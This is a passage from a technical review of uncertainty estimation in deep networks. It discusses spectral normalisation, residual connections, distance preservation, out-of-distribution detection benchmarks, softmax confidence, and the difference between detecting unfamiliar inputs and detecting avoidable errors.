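SNGP and DDU both apply spectral normalisation to a residual network, but SNGP did better than the softmax and DDU did much worse. Spectral normalisation therefore cannot be the main reason they differ. DDU's feature density measures how familiar an input is, and a familiar-looking image can still be hard to classify, so DDU's low score here is weak evidence of feature collapse.

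On simulated driving scenes with fading light and increasing rain, SNGP did no better than the softmax (0.853 against 0.854). DDU fell to 0.467, which is worse than chance.

Postels and colleagues also tested ordinary OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.925 for SNGP, 0.663 for DDU and 0.937 for an ensemble. The best result, 0.992, came from a method that doesn't constrain distances. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image and tell them from other images. It was also trained for longer and on more varied images, and its accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 90.3% for SNGP. Good features can evidently separate these two data sets without a Lipschitz condition.

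They trained small networks on MNIST digits at many constraint strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They computed the rank correlation between constraint strength and how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. A rank correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other and $-1$ if it always falls. The correlation was $-0.83$ for DUQ, $-0.43$ for DDU and 0.61 for SNGP.

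In DUQ, a larger penalty weight means a stronger constraint, so stronger penalties were associated with worse uncertainty estimates. In SNGP and DDU, the setting is an upper bound on singular values, so a smaller number means a stronger constraint. Tightening this bound had opposite effects in the two methods, but it is unclear which one it helped. The table of correlations refers to "regularization strength", and the researchers may or may not have reversed the numbers for these two methods. If they did, tightening the bound helped SNGP and hurt DDU. If they did not, it hurt SNGP and helped DDU.

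Only a method that trains the features so that the input can be reconstructed from them showed a clear benefit from more regularisation, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Postels and colleagues also found no strong relationship between regularisation and OOD detection for the distance-based methods. These results count against a simple link between constraint and benefit, but they are not decisive. The networks passed 784 pixel values into a layer of 100 units, so no bound on the weights could have made them preserve every distance. The researchers also varied the strength of the constraint rather than the distances themselves.

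### Residual connections without normalisation

Residual connections might prevent collapse without any limit on the weights. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* tested this in 2023 by comparing networks with no residual connections, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation.

The clearest results come from a two-dimensional problem. The centres of the two classes were at the same height, so a network could classify the points correctly while ignoring the vertical coordinate. Residual connections alone prevented this collapse. When the researchers loosened the bound in the normalised network, it behaved like the network with only residual connections. They therefore attributed the prevention of collapse mainly to residual connections, but their evidence consists of pictures of a toy problem, and they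 did not measure distances between images.

On images, the normalised networks sometimes detected OOD inputs better on the simpler tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not improve significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images. Normalisation also reduced performance on shifted versions of the familiar data. The researchers suggest that preserving a property irrelevant to the task lets the network rely on it by mistake. For instance, a digit classifier that retains colour may do worse when the colours change. The bounds that worked best on validation data were 4 and 5, depending on the output head. With bounds this high, the proof for residual blocks does not guarantee a lower limit on distances.

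In the same study, better pretraining greatly improved both accuracy and OOD detection. With DUE's output head on CIFAR-100, an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 gave an accuracy of 76.4% and an average AUROC of 0.817 over five OOD sets, while one pretrained on ImageNet gave 82.4% and 0.902. The AUROC increase of 0.085 is about as large as many of the gains that researchers attribute to preserved distances, so researchers comparing networks of different accuracy need to rule out better features as the explanation.

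Gillis, Spadon and colleagues published a related test in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* in July 2026. They trained a small convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then added spectral normalisation, and then a residual connection. They kept the trained features fixed and computed two uncertainty scores from them.

One score came from an ensemble of 32 linear classifiers, trained with the class labels and with a penalty that kept their weights different. Its uncertainty is the amount of disagreement among the classifiers. The other score uses no labels. It comes from 32 linear functions of the features, trained to be close to zero on familiar images and to point in perpendicular directions. An input counts as unfamiliar if the list of their outputs is long. The table gives the AUROC over ten runs:

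| Score and OOD data | Plain | Normalised | Normalised, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, house numbers | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.737 |
| Ensemble, the other five classes | 0.637 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| Label-free, house numbers | 0.305 | 0.315 | 0.202 |
| Label-free, the other five classes | 0.456 | 0.473 | 0.505 |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 80.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

Normalisation alone did not help the ensemble. Its AUROC for house numbers fell by 0.035, about as much as it varied between runs, and then rose by 0.096 when a residual connection was added. This agrees with the toy experiments from 2023. But adding the residual connection also raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and no network had a residual connection without normalisation. The AUROC gain could therefore come from preserved distances, from a better classifier, or from the residual connection, either alone or combined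 with normalisation.

The label-free score got worse on house numbers. At an AUROC of 0.202, it rated a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image in about four out of five pairs. This is partly because the score grows with the length of the feature vector, so a familiar image with a long vector can be rated as less familiar than an unfamiliar image with a short one. In a separate experiment, Gillis and colleagues divided the score by that length. On the plain network, this raised AUROC from 0.218 to 0.511 for house numbers and from 0.446 to 0.624 for the other five classes, with no change to the features. But on a small wide residual network, it lowered AUROC for house numbers from 0.794 to 0.300. A low AUROC therefore isn't enough to show that the features have collapsed, because the features may still distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images even when the score ranks them wrongly.

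Gillis and colleagues conclude that feature quality matters more than smoothness for the label-free score. When they replaced the small network with the wide residual network, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 93.5% and the label-free AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.223 to 0.792. The effect is large, but the new network also had residual connections and a different size.

They also compared four networks with the same architecture, three of them adversarially trained. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.922 with ordinary training and between 0.836 and 0.875 with adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a network smoother, but here it also lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that smoothness alone does not improve detection, but it doesn't count against preserving distances, because smoothing can also shrink the differences between inputs.

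### A benchmark with a known answer

The most direct test so far comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026). They measured how well networks preserve distances and compared this with the quality of the networks' uncertainty estimates. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets, where each input is a row of numbers such as the chemical measurements of a wine, and replaced the quantity to predict with the output of a random function plus noise.

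Because the researchers chose the distribution of these functions, they could work out which functions were still plausible after seeing the training data. This gives a correct value for the uncertainty at every input, which real data never do. If $F(x)$ is the value of a random plausible function, $\bar f(x)$ is the average of these values and $\hat a(x)$ is the network's prediction, the expected squared error is

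$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat a(x)-F(x))^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}[F(x)]+\bigl(\hat a(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The variance measures the uncertainty that remains given the training data. The second term measures how far the network's prediction is from the best possible one. For example, if the plausible values are 2 and 4, equally likely, and the network predicts 5, the variance is 1, the second term is 4, and the expected squared error is their sum, 5. The researchers call the expected error the posterior excess risk. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its reported uncertainty and the correct values.

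In the main benchmark, a version of SNGP reached a rank correlation of 0.65 with the excess risk. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but does not normalise the weights, reached 0.38. The two methods also use different approximations in the output head, so Wizgall and colleagues ran a separate experiment on normalisation alone.

They took eight other neural network methods and trained each in three versions: without normalisation, with it, and with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. Weight decay served as a control. If normalisation helps only because it regularises, another strong regulariser should help about as much. They tuned the settings separately for each version. All versions had residual connections, so the experiment tests what normalisation adds to them. Each method had 195 comparisons, from five runs of every combination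 of 13 data sets and three families of random functions.

To measure preservation, they drew 20,000 pairs of test inputs and kept the quarter that were closest together. The preservation score is the rank correlation between the distances of these inputs and the distances of their features. Averaged over all methods, it rose by 0.21 with normalisation and by 0.01 with weight decay. The table shows the changes caused by normalisation, with the last column giving the error of the normalised network as a share of the original error:

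| Method | Preservation | Correlation with excess risk | Correlation with variance | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.172 | +0.103 | +0.077 | 0.48 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.092 | 0.38 |
| DEUP | +0.345 | +0.108 | +0.258 | 0.44 |
| Evidential | +0.184 | +0.109 | +0.154 | 0.48 |
| SWAG | +0.237 | −0.080 | −0.135 | 0.62 |
| Dropout | +0.244 | −0.006 | −0.002 | 0.83 |
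| Ensemble | +0.179 | +0.002 | −0.021 | 0.78 |
| Bagging | +0.150 | −0.026 | −0.065 | 0.75 |

The first four methods, which all improved, compute uncertainty from the features of a single network. The two Laplace methods estimate how uncertain the trained weights remain, DEUP trains a model to predict the network's error, and the evidential method has the network output its own uncertainty. The other four methods compare the predictions of several networks or several variants of one network. They also preserved distances better, but none of them improved noticeably. Preserved distances seem to help only if the uncertainty score depends directly on the features.

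Weight decay gave the Laplace methods at most about half of the gain that normalisation did, and gave DEUP and the evidential method less than a quarter of its gain in excess risk. But this control is imperfect, because weight decay improved the predictions much less than normalisation did. It reduced the error of the Laplace method to 0.70 of its original size, while normalisation reduced it to 0.48. A difference in uncertainty between the two versions could therefore still come from the difference in accuracy.

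Wizgall and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a regression to the changes in each method:

$$\Delta\rho=\beta_{\text{pres}}\,\Delta\text{pres}+\beta_{\text{fit}}\,\Delta\log(\text{error})+\beta_{\text{SN}}\,s+\beta_{\text{depth}}\,\Delta\text{depth}+\text{a constant for each data set}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\Delta\rho$ is the change in the correlation with the variance, $\Delta\text{pres}$ is the change in preservation, and $s$ is 1 for normalisation and 0 for weight decay. If normalisation works by preserving distances, $\beta_{\text{pres}}$ should be positive, and $\beta_{\text{SN}}$ should be close to zero because normalisation would have no effect beyond the change in preservation.

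This held for both Laplace methods. In standard deviations, $\beta_{\text{pres}}$ was 0.40 and 0.51, while $\beta_{\text{SN}}$ was $-0.00$ and $-0.08$, neither clearly different from zero. Accuracy contributed less than preservation. The pattern also held among the normalised networks alone. For the same change in accuracy, each extra standard deviation of increase in preservation went with an extra 0.44 standard deviations of gain in uncertainty for Laplace and 0.64 for function-space Laplace.

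DEUP and the evidential method had the largest gains in the correlation with the variance, but they did not fit the explanation that the gains come from preserved distances. Among their normalised networks, those that preserved distances better did not gain significantly more. DEUP had both the largest average rise in preservation and the largest average gain, so anyone who looked only at averages would probably have attributed the gains to preserved distances.

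Results by depth further support the idea that the Laplace methods' gains come from preserved distances. Among networks without normalisation, deeper ones preserved distances worse for all eight methods, with an overall rank correlation of $-0.57$. This is expected, because the lower bound for a stack of residual blocks shrinks with every block. The two Laplace methods also gained more from normalisation when the original network was deeper. However, the tuning program had chosen the depths, so other settings may have differed too.

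This is good evidence that preserved distances improve some uncertainty estimates. The conclusion applies only to the variance, because the regression analysis did not test the excess risk. It is also limited to regression tasks on tabular data, with networks of at most four residual blocks. The preservation score compares test inputs with one another, whereas feature collapse concerns the distance between unfamiliar and familiar inputs. The score also depends only on the order of the distances, so a network that shrinks every distance to a thousandth of its size gets a perfect score.

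### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also ran an OOD test, in which they trained the networks on white wines and used their uncertainty to detect red ones. Normalisation raised the AUROC of the Laplace method from 0.933 to 0.982 and that of function-space Laplace from 0.950 to 0.976. But the distance from the white wines, adjusted for how the measurements vary together, gave 0.982 without any neural network. The normalised networks had recovered a distance that was easy to compute from the inputs.

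The researchers then chose red and white wines with the same distribution of distances, which left 134 of each on average. The Laplace method had an AUROC of 0.424 without normalisation and 0.580 with it, so normalisation helped even when this distance could barely separate the two colours. The average distance to the ten nearest training wines still gave 0.567, so preserved distances may account for the remaining gain too. An ordinary ensemble reached 0.666 on the same wines, and a classifier trained on examples of both colours reached 0.954. This is a single small test, but it suggests that normalisation captures only a modest part of what distinguishes the two groups.

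### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varied how well the network preserves distances while holding everything else fixed. A decisive experiment would compare networks that share the same architecture, output head, upper limit on slope and accuracy on familiar data, but differ only in how far apart they keep familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The network by Kinoshita and Toyoizumi offers one way to do this, because it has a lower bound of $\alpha$ and an upper bound of $\alpha+\beta$. A researcher could hold the upper bound at 4 and set the lower bound to 0, 1 and 2. If detection improves as the lower bound rises, the upper bound cannot be the cause. A network with a lower bound of 0 may still preserve distances, so the researcher would also have to measure the distance from each OOD input to the nearest training example in feature space, divided by the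 typical distance between neighbouring training examples. Raising the lower bound also restricts what the network can learn, so the comparison should use only networks that reach the same accuracy.

The missing comparison is simpler for ordinary image classifiers. Researchers could train networks with and without residual connections, each with and without spectral normalisation, and give every network both a softmax head and a distance-based head. These would include a network with residual connections but no normalisation, which the July 2026 study lacked, and networks without residual connections, which SNGP's ablation lacked. A fifth network could replace normalisation with an extra loss term that keeps the features of different images apart. If it detected OOD inputs as well as the normalised network at the same accuracy, preserved distances would be enough to explain the gain. If it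 preserved distances equally well but detected OOD inputs no better than the plain network, the gain would have to come from something else that normalisation does.

Comparing results on different kinds of OOD images can provide another check. Smith and colleagues found that normalised residual networks tend to keep coarse differences between images and can lose fine ones. If preserved distances cause the gain, normalisation should help more with OOD images that differ from the training data in their overall shapes than with those that differ only in fine texture. If the gain comes only from better accuracy, there is no obvious reason to expect that difference.

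## Should confidence depend on distance, and on which distance?

In the experiments on preserved distances, the goal is for uncertainty to rise away from the training data. Liu and colleagues offer a proof supporting that goal, but van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example where pursuing it would be a mistake.

### A game against nature

Liu and colleagues describe prediction as a game between the model and an opponent called nature. The model reports a probability for each of $K$ classes, nature picks the true class probabilities, and the model tries to keep its worst possible loss low. Inside the training domain, the model has learned from data what nature does. Outside it, nature may pick anything. If $w(x)$ is the probability that the input $x$ belongs to the training domain and $s_k(x)$ are the probabilities learned from data, the best report is

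$$p_k(x)=w(x)\,s_k(x)+\frac{1-w(x)}{K}.$$

ProoD uses the same formula, with a small network that estimates $w(x)$. Liu and colleagues assume that $w(x)$ is known.

The proof is short for the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). If the true class is $k$, the score is

$$1-2p_k+\sum_j p_j^2.$$

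Outside the training domain, the worst case is that the true class is the one with the lowest reported probability. The lowest of $K$ probabilities is at most $1/K$, and their squares add up to at least $1/K$, so the worst loss is at least $1-1/K$. Only the uniform report achieves this minimum. With two classes, a report of 0.9 and 0.1 can give a loss of 1.62, while a report of 0.5 and 0.5 always gives 0.5. The true class probabilities outside the domain do not restrict those inside, so the two problems can be solved separately. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a family of losses that includes the logarithmic loss.

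The argument depends on assuming that inputs outside the domain could have any labels. This is reasonable for the example of a chatbot that answers questions about the weather, because most other things people might type have no correct answer among its categories. It is much less reasonable for a classifier of handwritten digits that receives typed ones. If the classifier gets 90% of the typed digits right, a uniform report has a loss of 0.90 on every digit, while reporting 0.9 for the predicted digit and spreading the rest evenly has an average loss of 0.19.

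Training for low confidence can also reduce accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was trained to be unsure about a set of outlier images. That network was more than 10% less accurate than the other on altered versions of familiar images whose correct labels stayed the same.

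### Where distance enters

The formula contains the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, but no distance. Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs a good notion of distance to estimate that probability. Their claim is plausible but not part of the proof, and a model could learn to recognise the domain from examples of outliers instead.

A weaker assumption about nature gives a more direct reason for confidence to depend on distance. Suppose that the true probability of class A is 1 at a training point and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Four units away, it lies between 0.6 and 1, and reporting the midpoint, 0.8, minimizes the largest possible error. At ten units or more, it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the best report is 0.5. Under this assumption, confidence should fall with distance at a rate that depends on how fast the true probabilities can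 change. Distance should be measured in a way that makes this limit hold.

The definition of distance to a whole data set also matters. Liu and colleagues use the average squared distance to all the training data. Suppose half the examples are at $x=5$ and half at $x=-5$. The average squared distance is 50 at either group but only 25 at $x=0$, so a model that followed this definition literally would be least uncertain in the empty gap between the groups. The Gaussian process, which they give as the classic distance-aware model, is instead most certain at the data. Ataei and colleagues use the distance to the nearest training point or knot, which is 0 at both groups and 5 at $x=0$. They also allow distances measured along the data manifold instead of in a straight line.

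### An irrelevant variable

Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider a classifier with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random errors. The best classifier for these data ignores $x_2$. This classifier then receives the input $(1,1000)$.

The input is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, the patient is highly abnormal and the model should raise an alarm, but the model is right to ignore $x_2$ and answer as usual if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet.

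No realistic amount of training data can distinguish these cases. Suppose that in one world the label always follows $x_1$, and in another it reverses whenever $x_2$ is more than 10 units from zero. The chance of drawing such an $x_2$ is about $10^{-23}$, so both worlds produce the same training sets in practice, and telling them apart requires knowing what $x_2$ represents.

A plain distance already implies a judgement about how much each variable matters, often by accident. If $x_2$ is a length in metres, converting it to kilometres reduces the distance from $(1,1000)$ to the training data from about 1,000 to about 1. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it treats every variable as equally important, including the temperature of the planet.

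The example also shows why classification and OOD detection place conflicting demands on a feature extractor. Suppose the classifier has 100 irrelevant variables like $x_2$. Two patients typically differ by about 14 units in these variables, while patients with $x_1=1$ and $x_1=-1$ differ by only 2 units in $x_1$, which determines the label. A feature extractor that preserves distance has to retain all the irrelevant variation, which can make accurate classification harder, but an extractor that discards it may be unable to detect a patient with abnormal values of those variables.

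*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that networks also ignore many changes that matter to the task. The paper attributes this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not require a network to use every relevant feature once some suffice, and extends the loss to encourage the network to use them all. This change helps with the medical measurement only if the training labels depend on that measurement.

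However, discarding variation does not always hurt detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. Stronger neural collapse improved OOD detection but made the features less useful on new data. Tight classes leave more room between them, which helps detection as long as unfamiliar inputs land in that room. In feature collapse, they land on the classes instead. Harun and colleagues concluded that one set of features cannot serve both purposes, and they controlled the amount of neural collapse separately in different layers.

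### Distance between pixels

Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building known invariances into the network, as convolutional layers do for image shifts. Pixel distance lacks even this simple invariance, because an image and a shifted copy of it can be far apart.

Take an image of 32 by 32 pixels with vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shift the pattern sideways by one pixel. Every black pixel becomes white and every white one black, so the distance is

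$$\sqrt{32\times32\times1^2}=32,$$

the largest possible distance between two such images. Now compare this with changes of content:

| Change to the striped image | Pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Shift the stripes by one pixel | 32 |
| Replace the whole image with uniform grey (0.5) | 16 |
| Add a black square of 8 by 8 pixels | 5.7 |

The square changes only 32 pixels because the other half of its area was already black. A feature extractor that preserved pixel distance exactly would make the shifted stripes appear far less familiar than the image with a new object. An extractor can reverse this order only if its upper factor $L_2$ is more than 5.7 times its lower factor $L_1$, which means it preserves distances rather badly.

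Liu and colleagues argue that a bi-Lipschitz network usually learns a meaningful distance, because the upper bound stops it from reacting strongly to meaningless changes and the lower bound stops it from ignoring meaningful ones. But both bounds are defined by the same distance. If that is pixel distance, the lower bound forces the network to respond to the shift, and the upper bound limits its response to the square.

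Real photographs rarely have such stripes, but pixel distance is a poor guide for a more general reason. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out that most samples are about equally far apart in spaces with many dimensions. For two independent variables with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between random points averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. For 3,072 such variables, it averages 78.4, with a standard deviation of only 1. The effect is weaker in photographs because their pixels are strongly related. Franchi and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constraint and trained the network to compare its features with a set of learned reference points.

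### Distance between learned features

The usual response is to measure distance in the features of a network trained on a large, varied dataset. Liu and colleagues did this for text in 2020, using BERT, a pretrained transformer, in their SNGP model. They normalised only one layer near the output because they considered BERT's pretrained features already good at preserving distances in meaning, and thought that constraining the hidden layers might do harm.

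*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to images. The method replaces the output head of a pretrained vision transformer with two layers whose weights are random. Training learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Spectral normalisation divides both by the same number, which gives the head a Lipschitz constant of about 1 and leaves the relative spread of the weights unchanged. For each image, the method draws 50 sets of weights and measures how much the class probabilities vary.

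The normalisation limits only how much the head can stretch distances between features. For the lower bound, Schäfer and colleagues rely on the transformer, which they assume to be "non-collapsing due to pre-training". They tested the method on medical and industrial images with wrong labels, added noise or adversarial changes. When 15% of labels were wrong, the method combined with a nearest-neighbour score found more than 93% of them. However, finding mislabelled images does not test whether the pretrained features separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones.

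Another approach adds uncertainty estimates to a pretrained network without changing its predictions. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, replace the network's activation functions with Gaussian processes. Each process's mean equals the original function, and its variance depends on nearby activations stored from the training data. The method matched or outperformed other add-on methods at calibration and OOD detection, but it too can only use distances between the pretrained network's activations.

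*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested how well pretrained features can separate familiar images from OOD ones. The researchers trained a linear classifier on features of both, which a real detector could not do, and used its error to estimate the minimum error of any detector based on those features. For DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images, the error (one minus AUROC) was still above 0.05 on a difficult set of images from classes outside ImageNet. A nonlinear detector might do better, so this is not a strict lower bound, but the result shows that large-scale pretraining reduces the overlap between familiar and OOD features without removing it.

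Real detectors did considerably worse than this classifier, mostly because they used the wrong distance. The researchers measured each image's distance from the familiar classes, first with all features and then with only the directions that best separated the OOD images. The second method raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

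The same problem arises with a single variable. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring them by $x$ itself gives 0.921, because only large positive values then get high scores. If the unfamiliar inputs were centered on $-2$ instead, scoring by $x$ would give 0.079.

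### Why softmax confidence often works

Softmax confidence detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs better than chance, which suggests that it is related to how familiar an input is. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it typically reaches an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, and that methods designed for OOD detection usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They give two reasons why softmax confidence performs this well.

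The first is the arrangement of the classes in feature space. The logit of class $i$ is $\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert\cos\theta_i$, where $h$ is the feature vector, $w_i$ is the class's weight vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Training tends to give the weight vectors similar lengths and spread their directions evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. Pearce and colleagues fixed the last layer of a small network in different arrangements and trained the rest to tell three digits apart. Accuracy was above 99% with every arrangement, but the AUROC for distinguishing digits from pictures of clothing was 0.989 with evenly spread weights and between 0.695 and 0.736 with three poorer arrangements.

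The second is that a deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of them, or contains them in unusual combinations, so its features are small and poorly aligned with every class. With $K$ evenly spread classes and weights of length 1, confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta_{\max}\right)}},$$

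where $\cos\theta_{\max}$ is the cosine for the best-aligned class. One digit in their experiment had features of length 9.8 and a cosine of 0.64, which gives a confidence of 0.99997. A picture of clothing had a length of 1.3 and a cosine of 0.23, which gives 0.56, and the network's actual confidence was 0.61.

This and the findings of Kang and colleagues are both compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs that grow without limit. With two input variables, enlarging an input is the most obvious way to make an outlier, and a network has little to filter.

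Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to the failures of softmax confidence. They trained networks on each of five image sets and tested them on the other four. Average AUROC was 0.884 for softmax entropy and 0.926 for a density fitted to the features. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to confident extrapolation and to confusion with ambiguous familiar images, and the remaining 0.074 below a perfect score to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. The split varied widely between data sets. The first loss was 0.097 and the second 0.015 for a network trained on clothing, but they were 0.020 and 0.175 for CIFAR-100. The estimate for overlap is probably too high, because it includes every error caused by a poor density or an unsuitable distance. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, softmax entropy averaged 0.995 and overlap almost disappeared,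 but these tests compared very different subjects, such as satellite images and flowers.

More recent tests support a weaker version of the claim. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* still counts softmax confidence among the most competitive scores, but found that when logit-based scores accepted 95% of ImageNet images, they also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple probability scores were best at catching wrong answers, while the best type of score for OOD detection depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the images were. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) acknowledges that softmax scores can track how well the training data cover an input,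 but describes this link as indirect and not a measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

Networks trained on a narrow range of images may benefit less from filtering. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both softmax and distance-based detectors get worse when all training data come from one domain, such as medical imaging. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, give a striking example. These are some of their AUROC values:

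| Training images | OOD images | Softmax | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 |
| Blood cells | Blood cells from another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Amyloid plaques | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.961 |
| Amyloid plaques | Plaques from another source | 0.464 | 0.448 |

The blood-cell classifier was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, although it classified 98.4% of its own test images correctly. SNGP corrected this almost completely.

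In the second and fourth rows, the OOD images come from a different source but show the same kind of material, and the plaques also have the same class labels. SNGP flagged the blood cells but not the plaques. Its AUROC of 0.448 on the plaques counts as a failure in the benchmark, but if the network classifies those plaques correctly, a pathologist would not want a warning about them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and avoidable errors

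Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, separate the two aims mathematically. If the goal is to tell OOD inputs from familiar ones, the best possible score is the ratio of their densities,

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

which does not depend on the labels at all. If the goal is to find avoidable errors, the best score is the regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. If the model is wrong 30% of the time on a certain input and nobody could be wrong less than 10% of the time, the regret is 0.2.

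The density of familiar inputs is practically zero at $(1,1000)$, so a density ratio flags this input whether $x_2$ is a medical measurement or the temperature of a planet. If $x_2$ is the planet's temperature, no other prediction would be better than the model's, so the regret is zero. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, the regret is large when extreme values change the diagnosis. A user therefore needs the density ratio to detect an unusual patient and the regret to judge whether to trust the diagnosis.

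Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods, including SNGP and DDU, on both tasks. They estimated regret on CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about fifty people. With the logarithmic loss, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the OOD images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were more distant. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, for photographs of faces with several age estimates each. A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore be poor at finding its own avoidable errors. But they measured regret only on familiar test images, so these rankings do not show which methods best predict errors on inputs far from the training data.
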